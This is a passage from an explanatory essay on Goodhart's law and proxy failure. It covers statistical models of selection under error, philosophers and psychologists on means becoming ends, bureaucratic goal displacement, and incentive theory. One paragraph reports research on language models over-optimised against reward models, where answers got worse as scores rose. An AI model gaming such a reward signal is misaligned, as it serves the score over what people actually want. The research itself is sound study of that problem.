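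El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed kind. In this case the proxy can even rank the top options backwards. Suppose that errors of at least a given size average one and a half times that size. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 100 to score 100 or more, so options like it that reach that score average 150. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 99. Errors of at least 99 average 148.5, so these options average 149.5. Among options scoring at least 100, the worse ones therefore tend to score slightly higher.

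They also calculated how selective someone can safely be when such errors are possible. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing anything narrower than about the top half may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent, and safely choosing the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far too strict for normal noise, where choosing one rota in 1,000 still helped at a correlation of 0.71. They are also too strict when the goal itself has a heavy tail. In one such case, selection became counterproductive only at about the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the very best options.

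So a manager needs to know how large the errors can get, and the correlation gives little information about that. Thomas and Kwa warn against assuming a normal distribution by default, because its tails are much lighter than those of most real quantities.

### Errors that depend on the goal

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting by the proxy does no worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy the error's tail. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post thought that the error and the goal are usually related. For example, smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dolls, and the dolls are not random noise. Thomas and Kwa had already said that the error is not independent of the goal in real life, partly because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge.

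Kwa and colleagues give an example with no heavy tails. True values follow the standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for options more than one standard deviation above or below average, but for the mediocre options in between it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. About one option in 27,000 is mediocre but scores above 8 because of noise, while fewer than one in a quadrillion has a true value above 8. Even under very strict selection, almost every winner is mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say the winners' average true value approaches zero as selection gets stricter, but it actually approaches 1, because the best of the mediocre options need the least noise to win. The winners are still better on average than a random choice, but an exceptional option has almost no chance of winning.

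El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a much worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, so the proxy looks equally trustworthy everywhere. But worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, the highest scores increasingly go to terrible options, and the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and proposed names for four outcomes.

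| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The goal approaches its maximum and the proxy still helps to rank the top options | The goal's tail is heavier than the error's |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum but the proxy stops ranking the top options | Normal goal and normal noise |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, independent heavy-tailed error |
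| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest for the worst options |

The terminology is not settled. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any case in which the proxy ranks the top options backwards, including some called weak here.

The benign outcome shows why Strathern's wording can be true and fairly harmless. When both quantities are normal, a strict cut-off leaves a group of options whose scores are all just above it. The scores hardly differ, so they can't say much about which option is best, but the group as a whole is still far better than average. For a high cut-off m, the average goal in the group is about

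m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this gives half of m, as it did for the rotas. The goal keeps rising with m as long as a + c is positive, which only means that the proxy and the goal were positively correlated to begin with. With normal quantities, then, even a related error can't turn a useful proxy into a harmful one.

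Heavy tails remove that protection. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, the goal cannot fall below zero, and low values of it go with large errors. As the cut-off rises, the average goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer once the error depends on the goal. For example, doubling the cut-off might divide the average goal by eight with a lighter tail and by four with a heavier one.

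Measurements from machine learning also suggest that a proxy's errors depend on the quality of what it scores. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate each answer. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, which should be safe to optimise if the errors are independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising such scores too far made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think dependent errors are the most likely explanation, though the models Gao's team used may have had heavier tails. The optimisation method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that picking the best of a limited number of answers avoids the most severe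 failures under some heavy-tailed rewards, while a common training method does not.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how hard to optimise a proxy. Under its assumptions, a proxy that carries too little information about the goal leads to catastrophe if a sufficiently capable agent maximises it. But however little information people can supply, some proxy will improve on the present situation if the agent's abilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Detail follows the same pattern in the formula x − x²/20, which gives the value to the client of a model with x units of detail. A modeller who maximises only detail, but whose budget runs out after 12 units, produces a model worth 4.8 out of a possible 5.

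## How people come to want the proxy itself

People sometimes come to want the proxy itself, even when it is working well. The central banks that set targets for the money supply still wanted low inflation, and the manager comparing rotas still wanted short waits. But someone who starts a diary of their runs to get fit may succeed and then find that a run they forgot to record feels wasted. Philosophers and sociologists wrote about this long before anyone ran experiments on it, and some of them thought it a normal part of life.

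### Means that outgrow their ends

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger thought that people do much of their reasoning with useful fictions, which are assumptions they know are false but that lead to correct results. For example, an astronomer calculating an orbit can treat the Sun and the Earth as points because their size makes almost no difference to the answer. Vaihinger wrote the core of this theory in 1876 and published it in 1911.

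The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hans Vaihinger* describes Vaihinger's "Law of Preponderance of the Means over the End", which holds that a means often develops further than its purpose requires. He applied it to thought. Following Schopenhauer and Darwin, he believed the mind began as a tool for staying alive, which takes only enough understanding to predict events and plan a response. In his view, thought then developed well beyond this, became detached from its original purpose and led to problems it could not solve.

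A model can grow too large without becoming an end in itself. The clinic's model could be far bigger than the staffing question requires even if the modeller cared only about the nurse. Vaihinger came closer to describing a change of aim. *Philosophy of Modeling in the 1870s* (Podnieks, 2021) describes his view that people tend to turn a fiction into a hypothesis, which might be true, and then into a dogma, which they no longer doubt.

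One of his examples was Adam Smith's economics, which he thought deliberately simplified human behaviour by assuming that people act only from self-interest. Smith's followers took this assumption for a claim about how people really behave, and some came to believe that people had to behave that way. This is doubtful as history, since Smith also wrote a book about sympathy and moral judgement. But the same thing could easily happen to any model. A modeller leaves out most of human nature to make a problem manageable, and later users take what remains for a full description, or even for advice.

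Vaihinger thought that using an assumption you know to be false creates mental tension, which people relieve by coming to believe it. Only a well-trained mind, he thought, can keep treating it as a fiction. He compared fictions to scaffolding, which builders take down when they have finished. Believing a fiction is not always a mistake, though. One of his favourite examples was the atom, and physicists later showed that atoms exist, although not as the sizeless points he had in mind.

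In *Philosophy of Money* (1900), the sociologist Georg Simmel treated money as the most extreme example of a means becoming an end. He thought some narrowing of attention is efficient, because a person reaches a distant goal sooner by concentrating on the next step as if it were the goal. Money is the next step towards almost everything. The essay *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money* explains that this makes money so attractive, although it is good for nothing in itself. A hundred dollars could buy a coat, a train ticket or a good dinner, but whoever buys the coat gives up the other possibilities, so the money can seem worth more than anything it buys.

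Most savers, even those without a plan, may want money only as a means, because having it keeps their options open. This is harder to say of a miser who would not spend the money under any circumstances, because an option that nobody will ever use has no instrumental value.

Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned the same idea into a general theory of motivation. Many psychologists of the time traced adult motives to a few basic drives, such as hunger and sex. Allport agreed that motives may start this way, but argued that they later become independent of those drives, just as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed. For example, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living, then becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up devoted to the subject for life.

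Allport's evidence was mixed. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept it up when they were full, and rats trained on a long path kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. But a habit can persist without any desire behind it, as when a commuter absent-mindedly drives to their old office.

Allport also cited experiments from the 1920s in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones and tended to go back to them. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined the results of many such studies and found no general memory advantage for interrupted tasks. It did find a tendency to return to them, which matters more to Allport's theory.

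He also claimed that workers who speed up for a bonus keep up the pace after the bonus ends. Rewards can also have the opposite effect. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Lepper, Greene and Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing. Those who had drawn for a promised certificate later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. The certificate seems to have made drawing, which these children had done for its own sake, more like a means to a reward.

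The psychologist William McDougall had raised a more basic objection to such theories. If practice turns a means into a motive, people should be driven hardest by the skills they have practised most, yet hardly anyone enjoys getting dressed for its own sake. Allport accepted this and revised his theory to say that only unfinished skills motivate people. Someone learning to drive is eager to drive, but once competent, they drive just to get somewhere. On this view, interests such as art and science last because nobody can ever complete them.

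### Points that buy nothing better

In Simmel's account, money is useful because it can buy almost anything. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) examines what happens when people earn a token that can buy very little. It calls such a token a medium, which is something people receive for their effort and can exchange for something they want, but which has no value in itself.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes one of four experiments. Students could work for six minutes to earn a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes to earn a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task, as expected, since people generally prefer vanilla. A second group had the same choice with points added. Six minutes earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for the vanilla, or 100 for the pistachio. More than half of this group chose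 the longer task, although each task still led to the same ice cream.

The seventh minute looks worthwhile in points, because it earns 40 when each of the first six earns only 10, but it leads to a flavour of ice cream that most people like less. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they found two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain reward look certain, as when a task always earns 100 points but the points can only be exchanged for a ticket in a prize draw. It can also hide diminishing returns. Suppose that one hour's work earns 10 free songs, a second hour adds 5 and a third adds 2. Many people would stop after the second hour. If each hour instead earns 100 points, which they exchange for the same songs at the end, the third hour looks as productive as the first.

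The students in the ice cream experiment may instead have taken the 100 points required for pistachio as a sign that it was better ice cream, in which case they still wanted the best dessert. They also exchanged their points at the end. So the experiment shows that a medium can change a choice, but not that anyone had come to value points for their own sake.

Later studies found similar effects. *Means versus Ends* (Hsieh, 2013) describes a 2004 study in which Van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda asked people to choose between two airlines that required the same purchases, gave the same total points and offered the same reward. The airlines differed only in when they awarded the points, and most people chose the one that gave more for the first purchase.

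Hsieh was unsure how robust the effect was and tested whether it depends on people's beliefs. Sixty-nine people read a made-up article arguing either that markets never really change or that they can. They then chose where to put $5,000 of savings. A bank branch five minutes away offered $100 immediately, and one six minutes away offered $150 in three years. For some participants, the branches instead awarded 100 or 150 points immediately, which could be exchanged for the same payments at the same times. The points had more influence on people who had read that markets can change than on those who had read the other article.

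Each of the four groups had only about 17 people, so the result needs confirming. The choice was also less clear-cut than the one between ice creams. Waiting three years for $150 instead of taking $100 now earns about 14.5 percent a year, so a sensible saver could choose the more distant branch even without points.

Spiller and Ariely (2020) treat it as established that a medium distorts choice, citing the 2003 and 2004 papers rather than testing it again. They connect this effect to older research on how people think about money. In *Money Illusion* (1997), Shafir, Diamond and Tversky described two workers on the same salary. One received a 2 percent raise when there was no inflation, and the other a 5 percent raise when inflation was 4 percent. Asked who was better off in economic terms, 71 percent correctly chose the worker with the smaller raise. But when other people were asked who was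 happier, 64 percent chose the worker with the larger one. Most people can apparently judge a raise by its real value when asked to think in economic terms, but otherwise many respond to the number itself.

### Managers who take the measure for the goal

Managers make a similar mistake when they surrogate, or treat a measure as the goal itself, but their pay makes this hard to study. A manager whose bonus depends on a survey score has good reason to raise it, and can do so while knowing that the score isn't the same as good service. To find surrogation, researchers have to show that managers treat the measure as the goal more than their pay gives them reason to.

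In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments and found that managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal than when it depended on one. Suppose the clinic wants its patients to feel well cared for, and pays its manager according to a satisfaction survey. The manager can easily start to think of care as the survey score. If pay also depends on how many patients come back for follow-up visits, a change may raise one measure and lower the other. To decide which matters more, the manager then has to think about care itself.

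Another plausible explanation is that several measures usually cover more of a goal than one does, so a manager who mistakes the whole set for the goal will make fewer visible errors. Multiple measures might therefore reduce the harm from surrogation more than they reduce surrogation itself.

Pay makes surrogation worse, but managers also surrogate without it. One reason may be that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart, a theory that *Surrogation* supports. Vaihinger had said much the same about fictions. Psychologists call the general process attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one, often without noticing. For example, managers might answer "Did the score go up?" instead of "Are our patients well cared for?"

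Choi and colleagues (2013) found that managers who had helped select the strategy surrogated less, presumably because someone who chose a goal has thought about what it means apart from any measure of it. People who are given a strategy in an experiment have had little time to care about it, so we may learn little from their mistakes about a doctor who has cared about patients for twenty years.

### How a public measure takes over

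Surrogation may last only for a single decision. Value capture, as Nguyen describes it, lasts longer and affects more of a person's life. Nguyen's 2024 paper defines it by three conditions, which the example of a philosophy student illustrates.

The student begins with values that are rich and subtle, or still taking shape. Perhaps the student loves arguing late into the night and hopes to understand a few things properly. The student then enters an institution that defines success explicitly, typically in a simplified form and often as a number, such as a count of papers in highly ranked journals. Eventually this definition, unaltered, dominates the student's reasoning, and the student uses it to decide which topics to work on, which books to finish and whether the year went well.

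Captured values are adopted without alteration. A student who decides to care about publishing in only two journals, whose readers give good criticism, has instead adapted the public standard to a private purpose. Nguyen compares captured values to clothes bought off the rack, because the values were made to suit a large institution and may fit a particular person badly.

Institutions have good reasons to simplify. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that people who share little background can still understand each other's numbers. A teacher can write a page on how a student argues, with the student's habits and progress in mind, but an employer can't combine thirty such pages from different teachers the way they can average thirty grades. To make the grades comparable, the teachers have to leave out whatever only they would understand, which may include what the student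 most wanted to learn.

In *The Score* (2026), a book for general readers, Nguyen asks why scoring systems make games so enjoyable but can make work and education feel lifeless. Board game players also adopt a simple goal that somebody else designed, and they may pursue it fiercely. But they can usually choose a different game next time, and they stop caring about the goal when the game ends. People may live with a grade or ranking for years, and may have to give up a career to escape it. Adopting a simple goal therefore does not by itself amount to value capture, and it seems to matter a good deal whether people can drop the goal later.

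Nobody invents their values alone. Nguyen argues that people can usually adjust the values they take from others, and objects to those they can't adjust. A child who learns from a grandparent to value hospitality can work out over many years what hospitality means in a small flat, or for a shy person. Nobody can adjust a grade average in this way, because it would stop being comparable with anyone else's.

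Public measures can also protect people from arbitrary judgement. An applicant from an unknown school, for example, may prefer an exam score to an interviewer's sense of who belongs. Nguyen accepts that large institutions need simple measures. People can use them for institutional purposes without adopting them as a personal standard of success, although this is hard when their job depends on the measure.

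The lack of systematic evidence is a more serious weakness. Nguyen relies on examples, personal experience and other scholars' studies of institutions. These show that people sometimes describe such a change in themselves, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. People may also misremember what they used to value. For example, a professor may recall being devoted to truth as a young scholar but forget already wanting prizes. Other people start with little idea of what they want, so a metric may give them their first definite aim. Nguyen's definition includes people whose values are still forming, but they lose values they might have developed, and that is much harder to demonstrate.

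### Why a clear number is attractive

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), Nguyen suggests one reason why simple measures take hold. People can't investigate everything, so they use a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought about a question for long enough. This feeling is often reliable, because things tend to seem clearer once a person understands them, but a measure can produce the feeling without the understanding. The clinic's manager could talk to patients for a month and still be unsure whether they feel looked after, but the question can seem settled within hours if the manager looks only at the average wait of nine minutes.

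Numbers are also easy to compare. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone who sees both dictionaries can tell that 20,000 is more.

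Comparison probably improved people's judgement in this case, since a dictionary's contents matter more than its cover. It does harm when the quality that is easy to compare matters less than one that is hard to compare. A ranking lets readers compare everyone on whatever it measures, but not on teachers' patience or the quality of late-night arguments.

People also usually see a measure change before they can see progress toward the goal. A step counter changes with every step, while better health may take months to notice and could have other causes. Someone who wants to know whether today went well can check the step count, and caring about that number could gradually become a habit.

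### Does this happen to modellers?

A model's fit to past data has most of these attractions. It is a number that the computer reports after every run and the modeller can compare between versions. The clinic, however, may not discover for months whether hiring the nurse was right, and will never see what would have happened otherwise. Fit can also hide diminishing returns, as points do. Suppose the average gap between the simulated and recorded waits falls by a minute a week for three weeks, from five minutes to two. The modeller appears to be making steady progress, although the advice to hire has not changed since the first afternoon.

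If lasting interests are the ones that people can't complete, as Allport's revised theory holds, a modeller who enjoys the work is more likely to become attached to making the simulated clinic realistic than to answering the staffing question. The modeller has nothing left to strive for after answering the question, but can always make the clinic more realistic.

But Hsee's experiments were designed so that the extra points could not be exchanged for anything better, whereas improving a model's fit sometimes reveals a mistake that affects the advice. A modeller who keeps improving the fit may therefore be acting sensibly. Even useless work on the fit does not necessarily mean that the modeller's aim has changed. The modeller may be trying to reassure a doubtful client, or may never have thought of removing anything, like many participants in the Lego experiments. Employers may also reward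 the wrong things, which has more to do with how organisations work than with what the modeller wants.

Direct evidence about modellers is missing. The participants in these experiments chose rewards or acted as managers. Practitioners such as Salt and Box wrote about modellers, but they mostly inferred a loss of purpose from the modellers' work. A reader can't tell from a finished model whether its builder had stopped caring about the question, had misunderstood it, or was doing what the client asked.

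An experiment that nobody seems to have run could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could give modellers the clinic's problem and show a running fit score to half of them, chosen at random. Once a modeller reached a sound answer, the researchers would explain that no further improvement could change the advice, and offer full pay for stopping there. If those who could see the score kept working for longer, the researchers could fairly conclude that the score itself was part of the reason. But the effect might be brief. To find out whether the modellers had come to want fit itself, the researchers would have to leave the score out of the next project and see whether they looked for one.

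## How organisations turn means into ends

The clinic's modeller may keep improving the fit because an employer's rules require it or its bonuses reward it, whatever the modeller wants. Sociologists and economists both explain how organisations shift people's effort from ends to means, but they differ on whether people's wants change too. In the sociologists' account, officials who work under rules for long enough come to value the rules for their own sake. Economists usually assume that workers' wants stay the same and that workers put their effort into whatever is rewarded.

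### Merton's officials

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave his field's classic account of how means become ends in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). He called the process displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". He cited Allport's concept of functional autonomy to explain the psychology, and set out to explain what organisations contribute.

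Merton's account starts with a reasonable need for reliable behaviour. A tax office can't work if every clerk decides cases differently, so its managers train clerks to follow rules strictly. Merton thought they had to instil more devotion to the rules than the work itself requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Careers add to the pressure, because officials who keep to the rules can count on regular raises, promotion by seniority and a pension, and have little to gain from a clever exception.

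After some years, officials feel that following the rules is right in itself and stop asking what the rules are for. When a case comes up that the rule-makers never imagined, these officials apply the rule as written instead of adapting it, which defeats its aim. Merton concluded that the same devotion to rules that makes an organisation efficient in ordinary cases makes it inefficient in unusual ones.

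His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went as a member of Byrd's American expedition. The rule was presumably meant to test applicants' commitment to the country, and Balchen's service on the expedition was unusually strong evidence of his.

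However, we can't tell from the story what the officials valued. They explained that treating Byrd's base as American soil would mean settling an international question over which they had no authority. They may have regretted the result and still thought that somebody else should make the exception. Merton had little systematic evidence, and ended the essay with questions for research, including whether bureaucracies change people's personalities or select people of a certain type. If they mostly hire people who already love rules, then those people's goals haven't been displaced.

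In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the sociologist Peter Blau disputed Merton's explanation after watching officials at work in two American government agencies. He thought that officials clung to rules mainly because they felt insecure, and that those who were sure of their standing with colleagues and superiors adapted the rules more readily. An insecure official may know that a rule is defeating its purpose but follow it anyway, because superiors will notice a broken rule and may never hear about an applicant who was treated badly because the rule was followed.

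### Michels's party

Robert Michels had described a similar change in a whole organisation three decades earlier. His *Political Parties* (1911) dealt mainly with the German Social Democrats, his former party, which had a revolutionary programme. Workers could win power only by organising, and a mass party needed full-time officials, editors and treasurers. These people acquired skills and contacts that ordinary members lacked, which made them hard to replace. Many had been manual workers and might have had to return to the factory if they lost their posts.

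A general strike or an uprising could have led the government to ban the party and seize its funds, so the leaders came to avoid the risks that a revolutionary party exists to take. In Michels's words, "from a means, organization becomes an end". He is better known for the "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a few people end up running every large organisation. That is a separate claim, since a few leaders could dominate a party and still pursue socialism wholeheartedly.

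In August 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund Germany's war, which many people have taken as confirmation of Michels's argument. The leaders may have feared for the organisation, but they may also have done what their voters wanted, because many German workers supported a war against Russia. Even if the leaders were being cautious, they had not necessarily forgotten socialism, since they could argue that a banned party would never achieve it. But they had reason to doubt that argument, because the party's vote roughly tripled between 1878 and 1890, when the government had outlawed its organisations.

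Michels did not clearly separate self-interest from a change in values. An official who avoids a strike to keep a salary is acting from self-interest, and their values have not changed. Their values have changed if they are proud of the party's offices, newspapers and membership figures and would protect them even if doing so harmed socialism. The economists' account depends only on self-interest.

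### A bonus that draws effort away

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. One example they discussed was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by scores to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

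Suppose that a teacher on a fixed salary spends 10 hours a week on test practice and 10 on class discussion. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that people do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. The school now offers a bonus of b dollars for each hour of practice, which it can measure perfectly from the scores. Both activities draw on the same energy, so each dollar of the hourly bonus adds an hour of practice and removes half an hour of discussion. The new week is more tiring, and the teacher would want b²/2 dollars to make up for that. The school can offset the bonus payments by lowering the basic salary by the same amount.

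If an hour of practice is worth $10 to the school and an hour of discussion is worth v dollars, the weekly gain from the bonus is

gain = b × (10 − v/2) − b²/2

which is highest when b = 10 − v/2.

| Value of an hour of discussion | Best bonus per hour of practice | Weekly gain from the best bonus | Weekly gain from a $10 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $50 | $50 |
| $10 | $5 | $12.50 | $0 |
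| $16 | $2 | $2 | −$30 |
| $20 | $0 | $0 | −$50 |

A school that thinks only about practice will offer $10, because an hour of practice is worth $10. In the last row, this offer costs the school $50 a week, although the teacher works 25 hours instead of 20. Practice is still worth having and the school measures it without error, but every extra hour of it removes half an hour of discussion that is worth just as much.

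If discussion is worth more than $20 an hour, the formula gives a negative bonus, so the school should fine teachers for practice. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the fine fails if workers can lower their measured performance without any sacrifice. Teachers could then escape the fine by letting scores drop, so the best bonus would stay at zero.

If luck also affects the scores in the example, a bonus makes the teacher's income uncertain, and the school must also compensate the teacher for that risk. With enough luck and a sufficiently cautious teacher, the best bonus in the second row would fall from $5 to $2.50. If practice instead made discussion easier, so that each extra hour of practice added half an hour of discussion, the best bonus in that row would rise to $15. Whether a measured task competes with the unmeasured ones or helps them therefore matters at least as much as how accurately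 it can be measured.

In the most extreme case, a worker finds an hour of either task equally tiring, so any bonus for one task, however small, makes it worthwhile to move all effort to that task. If the other task is essential, the employer should pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing a remodel on time, even though delays are common and miserable. A bonus would encourage the builder to rush the details. Commercial clients can specify and check quality more easily, and they often do offer one. But the economists also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would cancel the deadline.

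Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the company at most 10 percent of sales and kept the remainder, before costs. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit, although they ran almost identical restaurants. According to the theory, franchisees own the long-term value of the business, so they will not ruin it to raise this month's sales. A salaried manager given the same share of sales might let the equipment and the restaurant's reputation decline.

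This contrast shows that companies pay people as the theory recommends, but not that a manager on commission would neglect the equipment. Franchisees may also differ from salaried managers in ways unrelated to their contracts, such as being more willing to take risks.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

A randomised trial in Kenya came closer to observing the behaviour itself. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied 100 primary schools, half of which offered teachers prizes worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary for their pupils' exam results. Scores rose on the exams linked to the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they were absent as often as before and set no more homework. The gains did not last after the prizes ended.

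The teachers put their extra effort into what the prizes rewarded, which looks like the economists' mechanism. The result is weaker evidence that the prizes drew effort away from other work, because attendance and homework did not fall. The study also can't rule out a change in values, since nobody recorded what the teachers thought good teaching was, and the programme lasted two years, whereas Merton was describing whole careers.

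The two accounts predict different behaviour when the reward stops. The teacher in the numerical example would return to 10 hours of discussion as soon as the school withdrew the bonus. Merton's official would keep following the rule even after superiors had stopped checking, and would probably feel uneasy about breaking it. Habit could also keep someone following a rule for a while, so researchers would need to make people think about the choice. They could give officials cases in which a rule plainly defeats its aim, and promise that the decision will not affect anyone's career. Officials who had obeyed only from fear or for pay should then make the exception. Testing the same people when they join and again ten years later would show whether the job had changed them or had attracted people who already liked rules. The experiments on surrogation were too short to show this.

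The distinction matters because fixing one problem may cause the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weak bonuses where the important work is hard to measure, and note that employers then rely heavily on constraints instead, such as limits on what staff may do in working hours. Merton thought that officials with fixed pay and many rules would come to value the rules for their own sake. A school that replaces its test bonus with a detailed teaching manual may get its class discussions back for a few years, but its teachers may then come to care more about the manual than about the pupils.

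### Is the failure inherent?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) treat both accounts as instances of proxy failure, which they argue is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal. They describe such a system as a regulator, which has the goal, and agents, which the regulator rewards or selects according to a proxy.

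In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi who feared plague paid residents for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead. Residents soon delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails ran about the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed. Some people farmed rats for the bounty and released them when the scheme ended.

John and colleagues think regulators can rarely avoid proxies, because they often can't observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, but still have to rank the options. Oliver Braganza, one of those colleagues, gave a simple example in an earlier paper, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*. Journals would like to know whether other researchers can replicate a study before they accept it, but they have to decide long before anyone can find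 out.

John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in ways that don't serve the goal equally well. A typist paid by the keystroke can earn more by typing more letters or, as typists at the Lincoln Electric company apparently did, by tapping one key throughout the lunch break. The failure can happen without anyone intending it, because a regulator that selects the highest-scoring agents will sooner or later select some that score well for the wrong reasons. John and colleagues apply the same argument to peacocks' tails and to addictive drugs, which act on the brain's chemical signal for value without providing anything of value.

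John and colleagues claim only that the pressure is inherent, and accept that other forces can hold it back. For example, a large bank that rewarded its branch managers for customer satisfaction soon found it was rewarding some of its least profitable branches. A company that persists with such a scheme will lose money and may go bankrupt, whereas a government department can persist for decades. Allowing for these other forces makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because if a proxy keeps working, the theory's defenders can always say that something was holding the pressure back. John and colleagues do make one testable prediction, that proxies diverge from goals more readily in more complex systems, but say nobody has yet tested it rigorously.

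Several of the commentaries published with the article dispute where the fault lies. The psychologist Bruce Burns blames conflicting goals. He argues that people constantly use simple rules as proxies without the rules becoming less reliable. Doctors can decide how to treat a suspected heart attack with at most three yes-or-no questions, and the method keeps working because doctor and hospital both want the patient to live. Counting tails might have worked in Hanoi if residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did. This is a good account of Hanoi, and it suggests that organisations should worry less about finding a perfect measure and more about whether their staff share the goal. But conflicting goals can't be the whole explanation, because the clinic's rotas had no goals and the manager's choice among them still partly reflected noise.

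José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, thinks the trouble often lies in the goal. No single measure can capture justice or holiness, so any measure an institution uses will be arbitrary. In Hanoi, the French were trying to build a new France in the tropics, and their sewers were an ideal habitat for rats, so no way of counting dead rats could have saved the plan. Fernández-Dols adds that institutions with hopeless proxies can last for centuries because people are content with the illusion of success. Churches, for example, survive even though their rites don't make everyone who performs them holy. John and colleagues had already conceded that failure can persist where nothing disciplines the regulator, so they and Fernández-Dols disagree mostly about how common such cases are.

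Jakob Kapeller and three colleagues, who study the sociology of science, object that many proxies were bad before anyone made them targets. Academic publishers make profits of 20 to 40 percent, which would normally suggest that they serve their customers well. But researchers write and review the papers without payment from the publishers, who also hold monopolies on what they publish. Profit was therefore a poor measure of these firms' performance from the start, whether or not pursuing it has since made it a worse one. Showing proxy failure in the article's sense requires comparing the measure before and after it became a target, which critics of metrics often fail to do.

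The evolutionary biologist David Haig points out that the more clearly an organisation states its criteria, the easier it is for applicants to game them, but the harder it is for officials to favour their friends. The rules that Merton's officials applied so rigidly also limit favouritism, because an official who is free to make an exception for a famous pilot can also make one for a cousin.

Jonathan Bartlett, a theoretical biologist, raises the most basic objection, that the article gives no objective way to identify a system's goal. The French officials could say they wanted fewer rats, but a peahen can't say what she wants from a peacock's tail. If people can choose the goal afterwards, they can find a proxy failure almost anywhere. Bartlett recommends a test from the philosophy of biology, under which a process has a goal if the system must spend energy to reach it and reaching it helps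 to keep the system going. This may work for animals, but it gives an odd answer for organisations. The survival of Michels's party would easily pass the test, but socialism probably would not, because achieving it might have left the party with nothing to do.

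## Lost purposes in rationality writing

Sociologists and economists looked for the cause of displaced goals in rules, careers and pay. *Lost Purposes*, a 2007 essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, started instead from decision theory, with the example of a person driving to the supermarket for chocolate. Yudkowsky uses "lost purpose" to mean an activity that continues after it has stopped serving its original goal. Dozens of later posts refer to the essay on LessWrong, an online forum about using probability and decision theory to reason better.

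### Chocolate and car doors

To get the chocolate, the driver has to reach the supermarket, which means opening the car door, which takes keys. Decision theory values each step by what it is likely to lead to. Suppose the chocolate is worth $10 to the driver, the trip costs $2 in fuel and time, and the shop has chocolate in stock nine days out of ten. Then

value of setting out = 0.9 × 10 − 2 = $7

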